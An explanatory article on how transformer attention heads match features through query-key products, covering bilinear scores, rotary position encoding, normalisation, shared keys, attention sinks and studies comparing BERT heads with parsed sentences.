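# How attention heads match features through queries and keys, and how to test it

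## What an attention head does and what it would mean to read a feature

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of a transformer contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At every token, a head divides its attention among the tokens it has access to and takes in information from them in those proportions. It sets the proportions by comparing a query, which is a vector computed at the token receiving the information, with keys, which are vectors computed at each token that might supply it.

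Researchers often describe an attention head by the properties its query-key comparison responds to. For example, one head may favour names and another plural nouns. A description like this combines several claims, and researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

### The residual stream

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds its results to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

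The stream does no computing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and can have tens of thousands in large models. The direction in which a vector points matters, but its single entries have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour.

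### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the stream vector at position $i$. (Most models rescale this vector before the head receives it, a step that the formulas here leave out.) The head multiplies the vectors by three matrices of learned weights:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value. Each is much shorter than the stream vector, often 64 or 128 entries long. In GPT-2 small, each projection reduces 768 entries to 64.

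The attention score for the pair of positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The full formula includes the division, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). Elhage and colleagues omit it, which changes only the scale of the scores. In GPT-2 and similar models, $j$ runs over position $i$ and every position before it. In BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words, $j$ runs over the whole sentence.

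A function called the softmax then converts the scores for position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the weights, so a position gains attention only when its score rises relative to the others.

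Finally, the head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to full length, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

### Routing and transport

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where the head takes information from (routing). $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what the head carries over from there (transport). The literature, including *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), usually calls these pairs the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit". Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the second run is a linear function of the tokens and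 no longer uses the queries and keys.

The split between routing and transport can cause errors, which are visible in very small models. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models in which a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Through routing, the head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Transport from "keep" then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of the preposition. The same head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

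The indirect object identification (IOI) task lets one measure routing and transport separately in a real model. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and traces most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the "name movers", act at the last token. Their routing favours the right name, which receives 0.59 of their attention on average. To test transport without the attention weights, the researchers took the stream vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than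 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. A name mover would evidently copy "John" just as readily if it attended to "John", so the explanation for "Mary" must lie in the queries and keys.

Transport is easy to mistake for routing when the feature is grammatical. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in somewhat larger models that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model conjugate verbs. Such a head carries number information, but number may not have affected where the head attended. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier analysis froze the attention weights and found a strong path from the first "Sally" to the prediction. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,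 2025) points out that this does not explain why the heads attended to "Sally".

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as one or a few directions in a vector space. If the unit vector $f$ is the direction for "plural", then the dot product $f \cdot x$ measures how strongly the stream vector $x$ points that way. We can list a model's heads and neurons from its architecture alone, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also draws this distinction.

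A property with more than two values needs more than one direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) assigns $C-1$ directions to a property with $C$ classes, because a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its class scores. A set of 12 parts of speech therefore gets 11 directions, and singular versus plural gets one. A property's feature subspace consists of all linear combinations of its directions.

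Real models are less neat than the count suggests, because a single feature may involve several directions. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got their strongest results for grammatical number in BERT with a subspace of 8 dimensions out of 768. When they pushed the layer 8 vectors at every position in the sentence to the opposite side of this subspace, BERT's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that BERT relies on different directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs. A head might therefore respond to plural nouns but not to plural verbs.

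Studies in this literature often use two tools to find such directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a known property from a model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to express each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, without being given a list of properties to look for.

### Present, read and used

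A feature is *present* in a head's input if one can decode it from the stream vectors the head receives. The head *reads* the feature if its attention scores depend on the feature. The model *uses* that reading if this dependence affects the model's output.

The model should continue the text "The dogs near the tree" with "bark", not "barks". Suppose that a head is active at "tree", and that the stream vector at "dogs" contains a plural direction that a probe picks up without error. The head's key matrix turns 768 entries into 64, so it maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes the same limit for query weights, which span a subspace with only as many dimensions as the head has. If the plural direction is among those mapped to zero, the change in number from "dogs" to "dog" does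 not affect the key. The feature is present, but this head does not read it there. If the key matrix does pick up the plural direction, and "dogs" gets a higher score for being plural, the head reads number. But if its value and output matrices carry over only, say, the topic of the word, the choice between "bark" and "barks" may stay the same, and the model does not use the reading for its verb. The reading would also have no effect if it raised every score by the same amount, because the softmax cancels a shift that all positions share.

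There is a good deal of evidence that trained models can contain information about a property without using it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, trained a probe for a property and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. For 12 coarse parts of speech, the original probe was 92.3% accurate, and the deletion cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage depended on which directions were deleted. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the more common class. Deleting it did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.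 Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats these experiments and reports somewhat different numbers but the same overall result.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information near the output is a leftover. Models can also encode information that never had a function. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports models that encode properties well above chance even when the training data contain them only as random noise. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it uses in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a more recent model from Google, using a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing SAE features that mattered to both the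 probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets.

None of this directly shows whether an attention head reads a feature. Elazar and colleagues edited vectors after the last attention head, so their edits could not affect attention scores. Lasri and colleagues could decode grammatical number from BERT's nouns at every layer, but erasing it there hurt verb agreement only up to layer 8, presumably because the noun's number had reached other positions by then. Erasing number at layer 5 can affect attention scores, but it also alters the values and the input to the feed-forward layers. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model needed number to choose which position to attend to or as content to carry from that position.

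To separate these, one has to change the feature only where it feeds into the scores. Kamath and colleagues did this in their "Aunt Sally" example. SAEs on the residual stream had identified a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, active on "Sally". The researchers removed this feature from only the key side of a selected set of heads, leaving the values unchanged, and Haiku answered with generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Here the feature is present, the scores depend on it and the output depends on the scores. However, the result is for a group of heads, roughly 3–10% of those in the model, and the researchers suspect that other heads compensate when only a few are changed. A single head's reading could therefore matter in normal operation but look unimportant when a researcher changes only that head.

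### Prompts that differ in one respect

These experiments are interventions, and two kinds are common. Ablation removes a component, or part of its activity, and measures how the model's output changes. Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt.

The result of a patch depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Changing only the names gives several different experiments:

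| Names in the other prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Which name is the answer; its place in the sentence stays the same |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and whether it came first or second |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer; it still comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice | No single answer | Whether any name occurs twice |

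Suppose a head finds the answer by its position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there. Patching its queries from the "John and Alice … John" prompt should then have little effect, because the answer is in second position in both prompts. Patching them from "John and Mary … Mary" should redirect the head to the first of the two names. A researcher who had tried only the first of these prompts might conclude that the queries play no part in the task. The missing word is a name in every row, so a component that responds only to that fact has the same activation in both runs, and no patch between them will reveal it.

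## How the query–key product matches features

### The score as a function of two vectors

A query and a key are each a matrix times a stream vector. Writing both out in the score formula leaves a single matrix between the two stream vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The query–key matrix is $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) write stream vectors as rows in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, so the same matrix is $W_Q W_K^\top$ in their notation.

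The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. Doubling $x_i$ doubles the score, and doubling both vectors quadruples it. If a stream vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' scores. Suppose that $x_i$ consists of feature directions $f_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and $x_j$ of feature directions $g_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$. Then

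$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a \beta_b \; f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$$

The number $f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$ measures how strongly the head pairs feature $f_a$ at the query with feature $g_b$ at the key. The combination raises the score if this number is positive, lowers it if the number is negative, and has no effect if it is zero, however active both features are.

Every term in this sum is the product of a query-side strength and a key-side strength, so a feature at the key has no effect unless the query contains a feature that the head pairs with it. Contributions from features on the same side are added together. A head can raise the scores of nouns and of plurals, but it cannot reserve a high score for tokens that are both unless an earlier layer has written a separate direction for "plural noun".

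### Pairs of directions

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is also a sum of simpler matrices. Write $a_r$ for row $r$ of $W_Q$ and $b_r$ for row $r$ of $W_K$, both turned into columns. Then

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} a_r b_r^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} (a_r \cdot x_i)(b_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each outer product $a_r b_r^\top$ multiplies one measurement of the token at the query by one measurement of the token at the key.

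The two directions in a pair can represent different features. If a head multiplies "is a verb" at the query by "is a noun" at the key, verbs attend to nouns but not the reverse. Kamath and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads move information from "Aunt" to the name after it. These heads' attention scores came mostly from a "first name" feature at the query and a "title preceding name" feature at the key, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.".

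An attention score can also come from several feature pairs at once. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the key. Separately, a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle interacts with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, were weak. A single outer product would need one query direction that picked up both query features and one key direction that picked up both key features, so it would also contain the cross terms. The matrix of interactions therefore has rank at least 2. The researchers add that this account omits several other interactions.

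The rank of $W_{QK}$ cannot exceed $d_k$, because the sum has only $d_k$ terms. In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but they are computed from only 98,304 weights, and the rank is at most 64. In Gemma 7B, the limit is 256. Franco and colleagues checked how evenly heads use these dimensions in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. In every $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the weakest direction was more than a thousandth as strong as the strongest. So every dimension contributes, though some may contribute very little. The limit applies to independent comparisons, and a head may respond to more than $d_k$ features if their directions overlap (superposition).

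### A worked example

Suppose an invented head processes the words "The keys to the cabinet were". The query comes from "were", and the keys come from the five earlier tokens. (A real head could also attend to "were" itself, but this example ignores that.) The verb is already in the text, so the head would be linking it to its subject. A model generating text from left to right would have to predict "was" or "were" one token earlier, at "cabinet".

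The example needs three perpendicular unit directions in the stream: $v$ for verbs, $n$ for nouns and $p$ for number. The strength along $p$ is 1 for a plural word, −1 for a singular word and 0 for a word without number. Let the head's matrix, after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, be

$$\frac{W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_k}} = 3\, v n^\top + 2\, p p^\top$$

The word "were" has strength 1 along both $v$ and $p$. Each earlier token therefore gets 3 points for being a noun, 2 for being plural and −2 for being singular. The table shows the resulting scores and weights, and the weights the head would give with only one of the two terms.

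| Token | Noun term | Number term | Score | Weight | Weight without number term | Weight without noun term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.095 |
| keys | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.963 | 0.465 | 0.702 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.095 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.095 |
| cabinet | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.465 | 0.013 |

The noun term separates the two nouns from the other words but not from each other. The number term favors "keys" over the other noun. On its own, the number term would still give "keys" most of the attention, but the three function words would together receive more than a quarter.

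The weights depend on differences between scores. "Cabinet" scores higher than "The", "to" and "the", but it gets less than 2% of the attention because "keys" scores 4 points more, which gives "keys" about 55 times the weight ($e^4 \approx 55$). If the text were only "to the cabinet were", "cabinet" would still score 1 but would receive 58% of the attention. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, a property that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists among the exact symmetries of attention.

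The number term affects which noun the head attends to only when the nouns differ in number. In "The keys to the cabinets were", both nouns are plural, so each scores 5 and gets an attention weight of 0.495. In "The keys to the cabinet was", the query's strength along $p$ becomes −1, so "cabinet" scores 5 and "keys" scores 1. The head then attends to the wrong noun because its matrix contains nothing about which noun is the subject.

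### Why only the product has a meaning

Two dimensions are enough for this head. Its query can hold 3 × verb and 2 × number, and its key can hold noun and number. The query vector for "were" is then (3, 2), and the key vectors for "keys" and "cabinet" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 5 and 1, as before.

We can replace the two entries of every query and key with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. "Were" becomes $(5/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2})$, "keys" becomes $(\sqrt{2},\ 0)$ and "cabinet" becomes $(0,\ \sqrt{2})$. The scores are still 5 and 1, but among these nouns, the first key entry is now active only on the plural and the second only on the singular. The head, which looked like a noun detector combined with a number matcher before the change, now looks like separate detectors for plural and singular nouns.

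In general, one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $P$ if one also multiplies $W_K$ by $P^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose:

$$(P W_Q)^\top (P^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top P^\top P^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives this as a short lemma, and *Architecture Before the Formula* extends it to heads with bias terms. Single entries of a query or key therefore have no fixed meaning, and neither does the length of either vector on its own. The angle between them can also change. For example, multiplying the first entry of the query (3, 2) by 10 and dividing the first entry of the key (1, 1) by 10 keeps the score at 5 but lowers the cosine of the angle from 0.98 to 0.17.

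This freedom can mislead researchers who rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest change, multiplying $W_Q$ by a positive number and dividing $W_K$ by it. This scales the two matrices' gradients in opposite directions, so the ranking of heads can change even though the model behaves exactly as before.

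The product $W_{QK}$ avoids these problems, but it can be split into outer products in many ways. A standard choice is the singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions on each side perpendicular and orders the pairs of query and key directions by strength. These pairs need not match features that a linguist would recognise.

### Bias terms

Many models add a learned constant vector to each query and key, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Multiplying these out gives four terms:

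$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top b_K$$

The two terms with $b_K$ do not depend on position $j$, so they add the same amount to every score for a given query, and the softmax cancels them. The key bias therefore has no effect on attention in a model without rotary position encoding. The term $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ depends on the token at the key but not on the token at the query, so it favours some tokens whatever the query is.

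Kamath and colleagues observed such preferences in Haiku. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, a constant on the query side interacted with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads favour names in any context. Other heads had a constant preference for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, which grew stronger when the context called for an answer. The constant is part of how the researchers describe the stream vectors, as a sum of features plus a fixed part, so a model without a $b_Q$ can show the same effect. If all its stream vectors share a component $m$, then $W_Q m$ appears in every query and works like a bias.

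A constant preference for certain keys, regardless of the query, involves reading a feature of the key token, since the scores depend on that token, but it does not involve matching that feature with one in the query. Distinguishing the two cases requires varying the query as well as the key.

### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the stream vector before it enters a head. A common method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The score is bilinear in the rescaled vectors but not exactly bilinear in the stream vectors.

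On the query side, rescaling by a larger number shrinks all the scores for that query by the same factor, which makes the attention more even but does not change the order of the tokens. On the key side, each token has its own factor, so the order can change. Suppose "keys" in the worked example has an additional feature that the head does not read, and this feature doubles the length of the token's stream vector. After rescaling, the token's noun and number strengths are half as large, so its score drops from 5 to 2.5 and its weight from 0.96 to 0.68. A feature can therefore influence attention without contributing to any pair in $W_{QK}$.

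Kamath and colleagues handle this by replacing the normalisation with a linear approximation for the prompt being studied. The scores then split into feature pairs again, but the approximation is less reliable when an experiment changes the stream vector a lot, because the normalisation factor changes too.

Some models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise the queries and keys. The length of a key then no longer affects the score, which depends on the angle between query and key and on some learned weights. This removes the dilution in the example above, because the unread feature affects only the key's length. However, the features that the head does read now dilute each other, because they share a fixed total length. There are also fewer ways to change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together without changing the scores, because stretching one entry would change the result of the normalisation.

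### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so its heads can use position like any other feature. Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and many other models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts directly on the queries and keys. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different speed, ranging in the standard setting from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

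In the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ rotates each plane by an angle equal to that plane's speed times $j-i$. The head therefore has a different query–key matrix, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, for every distance. If a pair of features lies in a single plane, it contributes a fixed strength times the cosine of an angle that changes steadily with distance.

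In "The keys to the cabinet were", "cabinet" is one token before the verb and "keys" is four. If the noun term, worth 3 points, lies in the fastest plane and is strongest at distance zero, it contributes 3 cos 1 ≈ 1.6 points to "cabinet" and 3 cos 4 ≈ −2.0 points to "keys", so being a noun lowers the true subject's score. In the slowest plane, the noun term would contribute almost exactly 3 points to both words, and still 2.99 points to a noun 1,000 tokens back. The contribution would fall to zero at about 15,700 tokens and turn negative beyond that.

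RoPE need not make attention fade with distance, though it is commonly believed to. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* For any query and any distance, one can construct a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance, and for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance.

The same researchers examined how Gemma 7B uses its 128 planes. They measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane on ten Shakespeare quotations, and the slow planes had the greatest lengths. They suspect that these planes carry information about the content of tokens, since distance affects them least. This evidence is indirect, because the lengths only set an upper limit on what a plane can contribute. The heads that relied mainly on the fastest planes had clear positional patterns.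 For example, in one first-layer head each token attended to itself, and in another each token attended to the previous one.

One head in Gemma 7B combined position with content. It attended to an apostrophe, but only from the token immediately after it, as from "m" to the apostrophe in "I'm". It used the fastest planes, which can distinguish the previous token from the one before it. Calling it an "apostrophe head" would leave out its dependence on distance.

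*Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes a similar example in a protein model. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, and a circuit in the model predicts it at the first position with the help of a head that attends to the start token. When the researchers removed RoPE, the circuit predicted methionine at every position, not only the first. The content match was enough to produce the prediction at any position, and RoPE's rotation suppressed it at the wrong ones.

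Content can also affect the distance that a head prefers. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, describe the query and the key in each plane by a length $\mu$ and an angle $\phi$. With $\theta_c$ for the speed of plane $c$, the score before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is

$$\sum_c \mu^q_{c}\, \mu^k_{c} \cos\big((j-i)\theta_c + \phi^k_{c} - \phi^q_{c}\big)$$

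A feature that changes a key's angle in a plane shifts the distance at which that plane contributes most to the score, so the score does not separate cleanly into content and position parts.

To test whether mixing content and position matters, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed an encoding in which content affects only the lengths. They trained models on a task built to need content and position separately, in which the model must find a given letter in a string and then name the letter a certain number of places to its left or right. Accuracy was 11% with RoPE and 95% with the new encoding. The difference was much smaller on ordinary web text, where models with 774 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.85 with RoPE and 15.45 with the new encoding.

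Franco and colleagues restore a single matrix per head by applying the rotation to the stream vectors before multiplying them by $W_{QK}$, and they treat bias terms in a similar way. This gives the correct scores and makes the matrix easier to analyse, but it moves the dependence on distance from the matrix to the vectors. Whether two features match still depends on how far apart the tokens are.

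Some architectures limit the problem. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) uses DeepSeek's method of dividing each query and key into an unrotated part and a rotated part. The score is the sum of the two parts' dot products. The unrotated part has one fixed query–key matrix, so it matches features the same way at any distance. The rotated part depends on content as well as position, because the model also computes its keys from the stream vectors.

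RoPE also limits how $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can be rewritten, because a matrix $P$ that mixes planes with different speeds would generally change the scores. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that a whole head can still be rescaled. The query and key can also still be turned by the same angle within one plane. The division into planes is therefore meaningful in models with RoPE, but single entries still are not.

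### Heads that respond almost only to distance

If the queries and keys hardly vary from token to token, the rotation alone decides where a head attends. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads close to this limit in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied heads that attend to the token a fixed number of places back, which produces a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights. They counted a head as a slash head if the token at some fixed distance received at least 0.1 of its attention on average, over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. That is far more than an even share, though most of the attention can still go elsewhere. All three models had such heads at distances from 0 to 4.

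The researchers collected each head's queries and keys before the rotation and, for each set, calculated the share of the total squared length that lay along a single direction. If every vector in a set were a multiple of the same vector, this share would be 1 and the matrix of those vectors would have rank one. In each model, the average share over the slash heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and lower for other heads.

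Neither the stream vectors nor the weight matrices were close to rank one, so the near-constant queries and keys must come from how the vectors and matrices interact. In the first layer, Cheng and colleagues found that the cause differs by model. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings lie at a similar angle to a common axis, and the slash heads' projections mainly pick out this axis. In Qwen, large bias vectors dominate the queries or keys.

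When both queries and keys are nearly constant, the score before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is approximately

$$\sum_c A_c \cos\big(\theta_c (i-j) + \varphi_c\big)$$

with almost the same strengths $A_c$ and angles $\varphi_c$ for every pair of tokens. The cosines add up to a peak at one distance, whatever the words are. Two experiments support this account. On prompts made of random tokens, most slash heads kept more than half of their average attention at the fixed distance, and many had more than before. Switching off the rotation in about a tenth of the planes weakened the pattern most when the researchers chose fast planes and least when they chose slow ones.

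Cheng and colleagues sometimes describe both queries and keys as nearly constant, but their averages show only that at least one of the two is. If only the queries are constant, the scores can still depend on features of the key. A share of 0.9 also leaves a tenth of the squared length free to vary, and small differences between scores affect the softmax output. The random-token test is better evidence that the words matter little, but it averages over many tokens, so it would not reveal a modest preference, such as one for nouns.

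These heads are easy to mistake for heads that match features. In "dogs bark", a head that always attends to the previous token gives "bark" a high weight on "dogs", just as a head that pairs verbs with nouns would. The constant direction may also account for much of such a head's scores, even though it contains no information about the individual token.

### Keys shared between heads

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To save memory, many models have several heads share keys and values, though each head keeps its own queries. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one set of keys and values, and in multi-query attention, all heads in a layer share one set. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) name PaLM and LLaMA as large models that use such sharing in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*.

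Each head in a group has its own $W_Q$, and therefore its own $W_{QK}$, but all the heads share one $W_K$. If $W_K$ maps the plural direction to zero, no head in the group can match on plurality at the key. Otherwise, one head may pair it with plural verbs while another may not use it. Changing a shared key changes the scores of every head in the group, which complicates patching.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a corresponding limit on how the weights can be rewritten. For grouped-query attention without RoPE and with full-rank weight matrices, all heads in a group must use the same matrix $P$, so changing one head's queries in this way requires changing those of the others.

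Sharing keys and values between heads does not always make a model worse. O'Neill and colleagues trained models with different sharing arrangements and compared their prediction loss, where lower is better. With 2.5 billion parameters, the loss was 2.389 when every head had separate keys and values, 2.397 when groups of heads shared them, and 2.408 when all heads shared one set. With 6.3 billion parameters, the single shared set did better than separate ones (2.304 against 2.319), while groups did worse (2.354). They also tested DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses each stream vector into a shorter vector and uses it to compute the keys and values of all heads. If the compression loses a feature, no head in the layer can use that feature in the part of its keys that depends on the shorter vector.

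### Attention sinks

Attention weights add up to one, so a head attends somewhere even if no token matches its query. For example, at the second "the" in "The keys to the cabinet were", the invented head gives all three earlier tokens a score of zero, because "the" is not a verb and has no grammatical number. Each of the three gets a third of the attention, and the head adds a mixture of their values to the stream even though none of them matched the query.

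Trained models often send this spare attention to one fixed token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For example, when the previous token is not an apostrophe, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Barbero and colleagues believe the head does this using a band of slow planes, which would let it reach the start token from almost any distance.

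We can also give the invented head a sink by adding a start token before "The" and having a constant part of the query give it 3 points at every position. At the second "the", the start token receives 0.87 of the attention. At "were", "keys" scores 2 points more than the start token and receives 0.85, while the start token receives 0.12. The sink works as a threshold, because a match attracts much attention only if its score is well above the sink's. In "The key to the cabinet were", neither noun agrees with the verb, so both score 1 and the start token receives 0.70.

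Sinks can distort averages of attention weights, because a few tokens receive large weights that have little to do with the words around them. Cheng and colleagues therefore left the first four positions out of their slash measurements. But attention to the first token can contribute to a prediction. In the protein model that *Retrieval and competition* describes, the head's attention to the start token is part of the mechanism that predicts methionine.

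## Evidence from attention patterns

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect about a head, because the model already computes them. A researcher runs the model on some text, records the head's weight for every pair of tokens in a grid called an attention pattern, and looks for a rule that describes which tokens the head attends to.

### Comparing heads with parsed sentences

The first systematic studies compared attention patterns with treebanks, collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. A dependency treebank links each word to the word it depends on, called its governor, and labels the link. For example, a determiner such as "the" depends on its noun, and an object depends on its verb.

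Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 heads in the base version of BERT as a classifier that needs no training. A head's prediction for a given word was the other word to which that word attended most. If BERT had split a word into several tokens, the researchers summed the attention weights to those tokens and averaged the weights from them. They compared the predictions with the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, both from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent.

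Some of these links are easy to predict from word order alone. For example, a determiner often comes just before its noun. So for each relation, Clark and colleagues also scored a fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word the same number of places away. For direct objects, the best such rule picked the word two places to the left and found the verb 40.0% of the time, while head 10 in layer 8 found it 86.8% of the time.

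Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on a different treebank, using BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They counted a link as correct in either direction and added a second baseline, a BERT with random weights. The table gives the best head's accuracy for each relation, in percent.

| Relation | Best head, Clark and colleagues | Fixed offset | Best head, Htut and colleagues | Fixed offset | Random weights |
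|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Auxiliary and verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |

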